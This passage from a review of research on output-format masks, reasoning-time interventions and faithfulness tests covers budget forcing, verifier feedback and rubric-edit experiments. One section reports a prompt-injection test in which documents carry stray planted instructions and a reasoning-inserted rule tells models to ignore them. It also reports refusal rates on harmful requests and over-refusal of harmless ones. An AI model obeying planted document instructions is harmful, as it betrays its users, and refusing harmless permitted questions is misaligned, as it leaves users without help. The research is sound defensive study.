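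On all the mathematics and letter tasks, the combined format and validity constraints matched or improved the average accuracy for the same prompt. The masking theorem predicts this for masks on the answer alone. In another experiment, the prompt asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask deliberately allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.8 percent, even though Nguyen and colleagues accepted the substitutes as correct.

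The reasoning constraint, which forced replies to begin with "Let's think step by step", had mixed effects. On the school problems, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3.5-27B gained 2.4 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6. AIME scores varied by several points between runs, so these results are weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

### Valid replies with wrong answers

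A mask can fix the form of a reply but leave its content wrong, and this is clearest in small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, letters, object tracking, logic and tool calls. Ray only asked for JSON in one condition, and in the other used a mask to enforce a JSON object containing just the answer.

| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
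|---|---|---|
| Replies in valid form | 61.5% | 100% |
| Correct answers, whatever their form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers that a program could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid replies with a wrong answer, as a share of all replies | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask almost halved the number of correct answers, but the number of correct answers that a program could use hardly changed, because many of those given without the mask were in unusable JSON. The mask also created a new risk by replacing invalid replies, which a program would have rejected, with wrong answers that it accepts. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, was more accurate with the mask because it was poor at writing JSON unaided.

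Ray also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to fill in the details of calendar appointments. When the prompt requested JSON, all 200 replies were valid and 91.5 percent had the right details. When a mask enforced the format, all replies were still valid, but only 48.0 percent had the right details. Asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar program would book without reporting an error.

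Competition between formatting and reasoning is a poor explanation for this result, because a mask should have almost no effect on a model whose replies are already valid. The prompts may have differed, or the mask may have blocked some valid ways of writing the object, such as a different order of fields. All 104 failures had the wrong duration, the only field that required a number, so the software may have mishandled that requirement. Ray had to patch one of the two constrained-decoding programs, and SmolLM2's accuracy differed between them.

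### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A controller can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by letting the model reason in free text and asking for the format only at the end. The simplest way is to make two calls, one to answer the question freely and one to put that answer into the required format. Compared with formatting in a single call, using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 combinations and significantly lowered it in 2. The average improvement was 6.8 points.

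The second call sometimes changed the answer as well as the format. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 5 points below its free-form accuracy with one call and 7 points above it with two. Reformatting alone could not have produced that gain over free-form accuracy. The second prompt included the task description, so the model could probably complete or correct some answers. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a second attempt, and two calls use roughly twice as many tokens as one.

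A separate thinking span before the reply had a similar effect, significantly improving results in 43 combinations and significantly worsening them in 11. It did not help with writing. Making two calls improved writing, but LaTeX text still scored up to 7 points below free-form text.

*Thinking Before Constraining* introduces a cheaper method, called In-Writing, that needs only one call:

1. The model reasons without a mask, while the controller watches for a trigger token.
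2. When the model produces the trigger, the controller switches on the mask and starts the required form.
3. The model fills in the form with all of its reasoning still in the context.

Performance depends on what triggers the mask. In one version, the mask started at either an opening brace or the token that marks the end of the reply. When a brace appeared in the middle of a calculation, the mask cut the reasoning short. On school mathematics, this version did more than 30 percent worse than one that waited for the end token. The latter produced valid forms every time and added only 5 to 20 tokens.

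The October study compares three methods, all with format and validity constraints. In "Inside JSON", the model wrote its reasoning in a JSON field. In "Two calls", a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer from free-form reasoning.

| Model | School mathematics: inside JSON | Two calls | In-Writing | Last letters: inside JSON | Two calls | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
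| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 9.8% | 68.9% | 65.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 77.1% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 0.2% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

Weaker models gained the most from reasoning first. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 73 tokens when it reasoned inside JSON and 157 with In-Writing, which fits Lee and colleagues' suspicion about length. However, Qwen3-8B did best on that task when it reasoned inside JSON.

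Other studies also found that it helps to reason before formatting. Fan asked models to reason first and then write the heavy JSON form in the same reply. This raised Haiku 4.5's score from 54.3 to 82.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, close to their free-form scores of 89.0 and 59.6 percent. In a smaller test by Ray, accuracy was 26.8 percent when the mask allowed only an answer and 40.7 percent when formatting came after reasoning.

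### Unreadable answers

Scoring rules can create or hide an effect of the format. Some models put correct JSON inside a code fence, a pair of markers that Markdown uses to set off program code. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure because the prompt asked for JSON alone. By this strict standard, only 0.2 percent of Gemma 2 9B's unmasked replies on school mathematics in JSON were readable, and the model scored 0 percent without a mask and 86.7 percent with one. The gain matters for software that accepts only bare JSON, but a few lines of code that remove the fence could make some fenced replies usable without a mask.

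Lee and colleagues instead accept a correct answer even if the format is wrong. Their first scoring program for mathematics still rejected many correct answers, such as "10%" when the expected answer was 10. It wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of Markdown replies and 3.3 percent of free-form ones. When they used a language model to judge the answers, the average loss in mathematics fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

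The same problem affects free-form baselines. In the In-Writing experiments, three methods used the same Llama 3 8B reasoning about shuffled objects and differed only in how they obtained the final answer. Searching for a phrase such as "answer is:" gave 1 percent accuracy, asking a larger model to extract the answer gave 27 percent, and making Llama finish with a masked form gave 39 percent. Guessing among the seven options would give about 14 percent, so the 1 percent mostly measures failed extraction. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same 1,319 replies with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.6 to 90.4 percent.

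### Why the studies differ

The main experiments answer different questions about formats.

| Study | What changes | What the mask covers | How unreadable answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The prompt, then the mask | Reasoning and answer | Correct if another method can find the answer |
| Nguyen and colleagues, October study | The mask, with the prompt fixed | Only the answer, or both | Wrong |
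| Ray | From a request for JSON to a mask | An answer with no reasoning field | Reported both ways |
| Fan | The prompt | No grammar mask | The last number in the reply counts |

Lee and colleagues and the October study therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Both find that asking a model to reason in a required format can lower its accuracy, and both attribute most of the loss to the prompt. The October study's gains come from adding a mask when the prompt already requires the format, and its scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong. Lee and colleagues score answers more leniently, which removes much of the mask's advantage in making answers readable, and their grammars can still interfere with the reasoning.

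Verma disagrees about the cause in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Each conclusion could be correct for the models it was based on, since the same XML grammar barely affected GPT-5 nano but ruined GPT-5.4 nano's answers. The software that runs a model can also affect accuracy. Verma cites a survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same prompts and hardware.

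## Experiments that insert text or stop the reasoning while it runs

The In-Writing controller monitors a model's output as it is generated and switches on a mask when a trigger token appears. A controller can use the same kind of trigger to change the reasoning itself, for example by adding a sentence, stopping the reasoning early or undoing the last few paragraphs. These interventions often raise accuracy, but in several experiments a plain instruction in the prompt gives much of the same gain.

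### The control loop

All of these methods follow the same loop:

```
text = question + marker that opens the reasoning
repeat until the reply is complete:
    text = text + the model's next token
    if trigger(text):
        text = change(text)
```

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simple trigger that compares the latest tokens with a list of strings. The list might contain the markers that open or close the reasoning, or words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often begin a new line of thought. When the controller finds a match, it can add text to the reasoning or replace some of it.

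In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) show that a controller can delete much of a model's reasoning while it runs. The controller lets the model write 8,000 tokens, then keeps only the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model continues from that text until it finishes or reaches the next cut. They used this method to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to think for up to 24,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, it matched or beat a model trained with its full reasoning in context. The method saves more training time as the reasoning gets longer. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, they estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27.

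GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model, kept nearly all of its accuracy with 16,000-token contexts and no special training. It did worse on large crosswords, where the cuts can remove words it has already found.

### Instructions placed in the reasoning

Thinking Intervention usually inserts one sentence at the start of the reasoning. If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the reasoning begins "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The researchers compared this with a reminder in the prompt, "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." The two differ only in their position and the words "I should", so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of position.

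The experiment used 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The models were QwQ-32B and three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Compared with the unchanged prompt, the inserted sentence raised the share of fully correct replies by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. R1-Qwen-32B gained the most, but its gain was only 1.9 points larger than with a reminder that repeated the instruction in the prompt, so the reminder probably gives much of the benefit.

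In a second test, each document the model had to process contained an unrelated instruction that the model was supposed to ignore. The inserted sentence told the model to follow the instructions in the task block and none in the data block. The table shows how often the models ignored the unrelated instruction.

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Reminder in the prompt | Sentence in the reasoning | Both |
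|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

The sentence in the reasoning worked better than the reminder in two models, equally well in one and worse in QwQ-32B. Using both worked best in all four models, but some of the extra gain may come from repetition, because this gives the instruction twice and none of the four conditions gives it twice in the prompt. Performance on documents without stray instructions changed by less than one point.

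The researchers also tried to make models refuse harmful requests by opening the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Without it, the R1 models refused fewer than 20 percent of 200 harmful requests, and adding it raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. It also made the models refuse a few more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Compliance with these questions fell by less than 2 percentage points in the two larger R1 models and by more in the smallest.

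Sentences inserted in the middle or near the end of the reasoning had less effect, perhaps because a model is harder to redirect once its reasoning has taken a direction. A longer safety text led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Whether the text said "I" or "you" made almost no difference.

The researchers explain the advantage over prompting with attention maps, which show that later reasoning draws mostly on earlier reasoning and much less on the prompt. This fits their results for R1-Qwen-32B but does not explain why the reminder worked better in QwQ-32B. The method adds almost no computation, but it requires write access to the reasoning, which most commercial providers do not offer.

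### Forcing the reasoning to stop or continue

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons. To end the reasoning, the controller inserts the marker that closes it, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far. To prolong the reasoning, the controller blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found three.

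s1-32B is an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Budget forcing raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Its score on 198 graduate-level science questions rose from 56.6 to 59.6 percent. The AIME gains levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

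Adding a word seems to help, though the choice of word matters less. When the controller blocked the marker twice and added nothing, the AIME score stayed the same and the scores on the other two tests fell by 2 to 3 points. With "Hmm", the model scored as well as with "Wait" on those two tests and solved one fewer AIME problem.

Putting a length limit in the prompt was a poor substitute. The model could not count tokens, and it stayed within the limit in only 40 percent of test runs. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. A general request to think longer lengthened the reasoning, but the best AIME score from any of these prompts was 40.0 percent.

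Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, later extended the reasoning much further by repeatedly adding "Wait" in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on each of the three mathematics tests.

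Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, used the same three models but forced at most three continuations, with a limit of 9,216 tokens. They compared "Wait" with the explicit request "Critique your previous step and try again" and with a new token. They used reinforcement learning to train only the numbers that represent the new token. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics.

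| Model | No forcing | "Wait" | Request for a critique | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 78.1% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 88.8% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 78.4% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 93.8% |

The request for a critique did not help, although it described the desired behavior more clearly than "Wait" did. On the 2024 AIME, "Wait" made no clear difference to the two Qwen models' scores and raised the Llama model's score by 2.7 points.

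The scoring rule affected these results too. When Ringel and colleagues accepted only answers in the required format, inserting "Wait" appeared to lower the smallest model's accuracy from 66.0 to 62.9 percent, because fewer of its answers were in that format. When another model judged the answers that the scoring program could not read, the 3-point loss became a 2-point gain.

### Why longer reasoning can lower accuracy

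Ghosal and colleagues argue that forced reasoning mainly makes answers more random, and that the early gains are an illusion. They use a simplified model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers have a spread of s around their average, and the region of good answers has a width of r. The distance between the two centres is d. The expected score is then

```
exp(−d² / (2 × (r² + s²))) / √(2π × (r² + s²))
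```

With d = 3 and r = 1, the score is 0.030 when s = 1. It rises to 0.081 when s is about 2.8, because more answers reach the good region, and falls to 0.038 when s = 10, because most answers miss it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the score peaks when r² + s² = d². More spread can therefore only lower the score of a model whose answers already centre on the good region.

To check this, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured the entropy of those answers, which is higher when they vary more. On school mathematics, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. The increase fits their explanation but does not prove that the early gains were an illusion. In the simplified model, the average answer stays the same, but the recount of "raspberry" replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

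Another explanation is that the model may already have the correct answer when the controller intervenes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, split reasoning at words such as "wait" and found that further reasoning raised accuracy if the model had not yet found the correct answer and lowered it if it had. Budget forcing intervenes just when the model is ready to answer. If 82.2 percent of those answers are right, as in Ghosal and colleagues' school mathematics test, there are about 4.6 right answers for every wrong one. A forced recheck then lowers accuracy unless the share of wrong answers it corrects is at least 4.6 times the share of right answers it spoils.

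Budget forcing may do more harm by overriding the model's decision to stop than by adding tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they found that it hurts reasoning models. Yet their own model, trained to think for up to 24,000 tokens, kept improving when they allowed it up to 128,000, and their controller never overrides the model's decision to stop.

A model can also use extra tokens for separate attempts at a problem. When Ghosal and colleagues gave the smallest model 16,000 tokens per school problem, a single prolonged chain scored 11.8 points below normal reasoning, while a majority vote over several independent chains scored 10.1 points above it. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded that longer chains work better than voting, but they compared s1-32B with votes by the original model, before it was fine-tuned on reasoning to make s1-32B.

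Stopping the reasoning early can save tokens with little loss of accuracy. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues (2026) ended the reasoning once the same answer had appeared several times in a row. Across three models and five tasks, this cut the number of tokens by 2 to 55 percent without lowering accuracy. However, for each model and task, they chose the number of repeats that saved the most tokens without lowering accuracy on the same questions used to measure these results. A developer with a new task would not have that information, although two repeats usually worked well.

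### A prover that lists the valid next steps

Unlike the word "Wait", a verifier can show the model where its mistake might be. It can also prevent certain mistakes altogether, as in LogicGuide, a system Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. The model first translates the assumptions in a question into formal logic. To draw a conclusion, it opens a special block in its text, and a theorem prover lists every conclusion that follows in one step from what the text already contains. Constrained decoding then makes the model choose its conclusion from this list.

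In one problem, the mouse visits the tiger, anything that visits the tiger also visits the mouse, and anything that visits the mouse is blue. The prover lets the model conclude that the mouse visits itself, and then that the mouse is blue. The model cannot write in this block that the tiger is blue, because nothing implies it.

LogicGuide raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from about chance to 80 percent on one set of true-or-false problems and to nearly 100 percent on another. On 60 new problems about which calendar actions the rules allow, GPT-3 improved from 61.6 to 80.0 percent. The solutions are longer because the model writes the assumptions and conclusions in both English and formal notation.

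The prover guarantees that each conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but it cannot check whether the model translated the question correctly. LLaMA 13B, an older and weaker model, once wrote "the dog sees the cat" as a relation between two animals in one place and as a property of the dog in another. The prover could not connect the two, so the proof stopped. Such inconsistencies were common enough that LogicGuide lowered LLaMA's accuracy on one of the problem sets. The guided models proved something false in 1.6 percent of solutions, mostly because of a missing "not". When the prover could derive nothing further, the models declined to answer in 78 percent of cases.

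A model can also disregard a valid step. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep under the problem's odd rules. It then generated the claim that this contradicted Sam being a snake, and stopped without solving the problem.

### Returning errors during a single run

LogicGuide requires the model to reason in a notation that the prover can read. Bhat and colleagues' system, interwhen, lets a reasoning model think freely and obtains the checkable parts from a copy:

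1. After a set number of paragraphs, the controller copies the text so far. In the copy, it closes the reasoning and asks for the current result in a fixed format, such as the moves made so far in a maze.
2. A verifier checks this result while the original run continues.
3. If the result passes, the original run carries on unchanged and never contains the request.
4. If it fails, the controller deletes everything that the model wrote after the copying point, inserts a description of the error, and lets the model continue.
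5. If the model exceeds five corrections, the controller returns "No solution".

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. Token use is relative to a normal chain of thought and includes the copies. In the last column, a question counts as solved if at least one of four independent attempts was right, so this is the highest accuracy any method of selecting among those attempts could reach. The four attempts together use about 400 percent of the tokens of a normal chain of thought.

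| Task | What the verifier checks | Unaided | interwhen | Tokens | Any of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | The expression uses each number once and equals 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% | 99.5% |
| Counting turns in a maze | Each move is possible and each turn is counted correctly | 88.5% | 98.6% | 133% | 91.2% |
| Positions on a map | Each claim agrees with the description | 74.7% | 87.5% | 153% | 81.6% |
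| Logic puzzles, hardest set | The assignments fit the clues | 79.2% | 89.6% | 103% | 97.4% |
| Writing code in Lean | The code compiles | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% | 74.6% |
| Writing specifications in Lean | The specification compiles | 25.4% | 37.0% | 127% | 41.8% |

The Game of 24 took fewer tokens because the controller stopped the reasoning as soon as an expression passed the check. The unaided score shows how much models have changed since Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023. Tree of Thoughts left Qwen3-30B's score at 95.0 percent and used more than nine times as many tokens as a normal chain.

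Feedback was most useful in the maze and map tasks, where the final answer is only a number or a direction and does not show where the reasoning went wrong. On both tasks, Qwen3-30B did better with interwhen than it would have with perfect selection among four attempts. QwQ-32B also beat perfect selection on the maps but not in the mazes, where it improved only from 85.8 to 87.8 percent. Its token use across all tasks ranged from 88 to 187 percent of normal.

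Bhat and colleagues found that a prompt alone could produce about two-thirds of interwhen's gain for Qwen3-30B. The prompt gave worked examples and asked the model to write out its intermediate results in a fixed format. Without any feedback, accuracy rose to 95.5 percent in the mazes and 83.3 percent on the maps. Adding the verifier to this prompt raised the scores to 98.7 and 86.1 percent. Asking for orderly steps seems to prevent many errors. The verifier's messages identify which step of a particular run is wrong, which no prompt could do in advance.

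As in the search experiments, the people who built the system supplied much of the problem's structure. The verifier for logic puzzles already has all the clues in a form a solver can read, so the solver could probably find the answer without the model. The results for code are more relevant to practice, because the compiler that checks a program cannot write it.

### Comments from another model or a person

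For many questions, no program can check a partial answer. Wang and colleagues' system, Think-with-Me, instead uses a larger language model or a person as an evaluator. The reasoning model pauses at words such as "wait", and the evaluator judges whether its steps make sense and whether they have reached an answer. The evaluator then writes a comment telling the model to continue, stop, correct a step or change direction. The controller inserts the comment between special tags and closes the reasoning after ten comments if the model has not already stopped.

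Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter R1 model to respond to comments from Qwen2.5-72B. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, the training and comments together raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0 to 73.9 percent. Without the training, comments lowered its accuracy to 33.8 percent. Qwen2.5-72B would have solved only 16.7 percent of the problems itself, so the smaller model cannot simply have been copying its answers.

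The tight context limit made the baseline look weaker than it was. With 32,000 tokens, the same model solved 50.0 percent on its own. Under the 8,000-token limit, prompting it to think concisely raised its score to 52.7 percent. The comments and training together added about 21 points over that prompt.

The timing and detail of the comments also affected accuracy. It was 38.3 percent when the controller paused at fixed intervals instead of at particular words, and 44.1 percent when the comments contained only a yes-or-no judgement.

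The average reasoning length on the AIME fell from about 3,400 tokens to either 1,200 or 2,000; the paper gives both figures for the same experiment. Neither figure includes the text that the 72-billion-parameter evaluator read at each pause, so the saving in computation is smaller than the shorter reasoning suggests. The evaluator took about 22 seconds per AIME problem to comment, while people took 27 seconds and wrote much less. On a smaller sample, the reasoning model scored 61.6 percent with people's comments and 65.6 percent with the evaluator's.

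Wang and colleagues support their method with the information-theory result that relevant feedback cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the correct answer. This holds for an ideal reader who knows how reliable the feedback is, but a real model may misread good comments or trust bad ones. Accuracy dropped without training, which shows that useful information is not enough.

### When the verifier is wrong or incomplete

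Bhat and colleagues call interwhen sound with respect to its verifiers, meaning that any answer it returns has passed their checks. This guarantee covers only what the verifiers check. In the Lean coding task, the verifier only tests whether the code compiles, while the benchmark also runs it on test cases. With interwhen, Qwen3-30B still produced code that failed those cases, or no solution, in 28 percent of its attempts. Similarly, a claim about a map may fit the map's description and still be false if the description doesn't give enough information to settle it.

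The verifier also checks only the summary that the model writes in the copy. If the summary omits a mistaken assumption from the original reasoning, the verifier misses it. If the summary contains an error, the controller deletes reasoning that may have been sound. A verifier that wrongly rejected correct results would do more damage, because the controller would delete good work each time and eventually return no answer. Experiments that disturb free-form reasoning test whether models recover from damaging insertions of this kind.

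Language models were unreliable verifiers in these tests. In one of Bhat and colleagues' baselines, a second copy of the reasoning model criticised each finished solution, and the first copy revised it. This lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 74.9 to 63.2 percent on the map questions and from 85.8 to 80.7 percent in the mazes. Using such a critic to choose among four attempts was usually little better than making one attempt, although at least one of the four was often right.

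Think-with-Me got better results with a language model as the evaluator, but that model was about ten times the size of the reasoning model, which had been trained to use its comments. Evaluator quality still made a difference. Wang and colleagues measured how closely three evaluators agreed with human judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The reasoning model solved 63.3 percent of the AIME problems with an evaluator that scored 0.45, 73.9 percent with one that scored 0.51, and 76.6 percent with one that scored 0.68.

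## Experiments that edit a checklist, query or trace and watch the answer

The effect of an edit can be easier to judge in a completed form than in a chain of thought. If a teacher changes one entry in a grading rubric, anyone who knows the scoring rule can calculate the new grade, and a model that uses the edited rubric should give that grade. Adding "Wait" to a chain of thought may change the answer, but nobody can work out in advance what the new answer should be.

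Somov and colleagues used such edits to test whether schema-guided reasoning gives people the control they expect. They chose tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, so each edit leads to one correct answer.

### A rubric with one entry changed

Suppose a rubric has four items, worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. The grade is the sum of the points for the items marked True:

```
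before the edit:   True, True,  False, True     3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6
after the edit:    True, False, False, True     3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4
```

If the model answers 4, it has followed the edit. If it answers 6, it has kept the old grade, perhaps because it graded the student's work directly. An answer of 5 fits neither version of the rubric, and the model may have taken off one point for the changed item without applying its weight.

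The prompts in the experiment define the grade as the number of rubric items marked True, although Somov and colleagues describe the rubrics as weighted. In one example, a student had explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven of the eight items True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one of the seven, on how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, to False. They showed the model the same question and student's work again and placed the edited checklist in its reply, as if the model had written it. The prefilled text ended with "Final grade", and the model completed it with 6, as the rule requires.

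The researchers used two kinds of edit, which they call counterfactual edits and corrections. A counterfactual edit introduces an error into a correct structure generated by the model, changing the answer it implies. A correction replaces an incorrect structure with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate structure | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | Rubric with 6 to 8 items | Flip items | 1,233 |
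| AVeriTeC | Decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | Answers to 1 to 7 yes-or-no questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | Decide whether a statement agrees with a table | Database-style query | Change a column or an operator | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict the output of a short Python function | Execution trace with 3 to 15 steps | Change the value of a variable | 788 |

### Agreement before and after an edit

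The experiment has two main scores. The first, agreement before editing, is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the one its own structure implies. The second is stricter because it also requires the model's new answer to match the one the edited structure implies. Both scores measure faithfulness, not accuracy, so the answers don't have to be right.

In another published example, Qwen-3 8B marked four checklist items True for a weaker student but gave a grade of 6. After the researchers put in the correct rubric, which has two True items, the model answered 2. They present this as a successful correction and say the original checklist supported a 6, but the checklist they print supports a 4. By their own formulas, the case fails on both scores because the first grade did not match the first checklist.

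The table gives averages over all twelve models, calculated from each model's published results. The middle column counts every answer that matched the edited structure, even if the first answer had not matched the original structure.

| Benchmark | Agreement before editing | Agreement after editing | Agreement both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
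| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, which they put at about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks. Those figures fit the eleven smaller models. With the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the gaps are about 18 points on RiceChem and 24 on both AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. On TabFact the gap is only 7 points, but it could not have been large because the models so rarely agreed with their own queries.

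A model that always used the structure would still show a gap if it sometimes applied the rule incorrectly, because the stricter score requires two correct applications. If it applied the rule correctly 63 percent of the time, independently each time, it would be right both times in only 40 percent of cases. The actual figure for RiceChem is 46 percent. The drop from the first column to the middle one is therefore a better sign that a model is not following edits. That drop is 5 points on RiceChem and about 15 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval.

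Formatting failures also lower the scores. TabFact has only two possible verdicts, so even random guesses should agree with the queries about half the time. Average agreement was only 29 percent, which suggests that many models wrote queries or verdicts the scoring program could not use. Llama-3.2 3B scored zero on every TabFact measure, including accuracy. Formatting failures would also explain why agreement rose after editing, when the researchers supplied a well-formed query.

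The AVeriTeC instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't state how to combine the answers, so the model has to infer the rule from worked examples. A "no" can support one claim and undermine another. Some mismatches may therefore come from a reasonable reading of the checklist that differs from the researchers' rule.

Filling in the structure did not reliably improve accuracy either. For the eleven models tested with and without it, average accuracy stayed at 27 percent on RiceChem, rose slightly on TabFact and fell from 82 to 61 percent on AVeriTeC. The effect on TabFact varied widely between models. Writing a query raised Qwen-3 32B's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent and lowered Falcon-3 7B's from 86 to 56 percent.

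### Corrections and counterfactual edits

People usually edit a rubric to correct it, but most models followed corrections less often than counterfactual edits. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing the structure is more effective at making a right answer wrong than at fixing a wrong one.

Corrections should be easier to follow than counterfactual edits in one respect, because the question and the corrected structure lead to the same answer. A model that ignores the structure and solves the question directly therefore passes after a correction but fails after a counterfactual edit.

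But the two kinds of edit come from different cases. The researchers could correct a structure only where the model had made a mistake, and it probably made more mistakes on difficult questions. A correction can also change several entries at once. The correction in the weaker student example changed two entries, while the counterfactual edit changed one. The asymmetry may therefore reflect harder cases and larger edits as well as a tendency to ignore corrections. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines a related bias that arises when researchers test only the cases that a model answered correctly.

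Researchers could give the model the same question with two structures, one correct and one with a single wrong entry. This would show whether the model responds differently when that entry is changed from right to wrong than when it is changed from wrong to right.

### Why larger models may follow code traces less

In a CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, the correct trace contains y = 4 and the function returns 8. The researchers changed the trace to y = 7, which implies a return value of 14. But the model can still see the function and the input, so it could compute 8 without using the trace.

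A weak model may need the trace to get any answer at all, while a strong one can find the answer without it. The results for the Qwen models fit this explanation.

| Model | Accuracy on CRUXEval | Agreement before editing | Agreement after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 41% | 48% | 22% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 46% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 51% | 54% | 27% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 55% | 66% | 27% |
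| Qwen3-235B | 71% | 74% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 48% | 60% | 47% |

Qwen3-235B is the most accurate of these models, and its answers match its own traces most often, but it follows edited traces least often. The high agreement before editing is therefore poor evidence that it uses the trace. It may calculate the answer from the code and also write a correct trace, in which case the two match because both are right.

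Llama-3.1 70B follows edits more often than the smaller Llama, so size alone does not explain the pattern. The published scores count only answers that match the edited trace. Confirming that the large Qwen models used the code instead would require knowing how many of their other answers were the original return value, like the 8 above, and how many were wrong.

Larger models generally did better on the rubrics, with agreement after editing rising from 26 percent for Qwen-3 1.7B to 83 percent for Qwen3-235B. A student's essay does not determine a grade the way a function determines its output, so a model has more reason to count the rubric entries. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written steps to task difficulty.

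Whether the Qwen models erred depends on the purpose of the edit. They were prompted to simulate Python, and 8 is the function's correct output. A programmer who wanted to know what the function would return if y were 7 would need 14, but nothing in the standard prompt indicates that someone might have changed the trace.

### Stronger instructions

In one prompt, Somov and colleagues told the models that someone outside might have altered the structure and instructed them to trust it over the original context. In a stronger version, they called the structure the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted common sense, and told the models that they would be judged only on compliance.

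On average, these instructions helped little. With the stronger version, agreement both before and after editing rose from 46 to 48 percent on RiceChem and from 46 to 51 percent on AVeriTeC, and it hardly changed for most models on TabFact. This suggests that the models did not fail only because they took the edits for mistakes.

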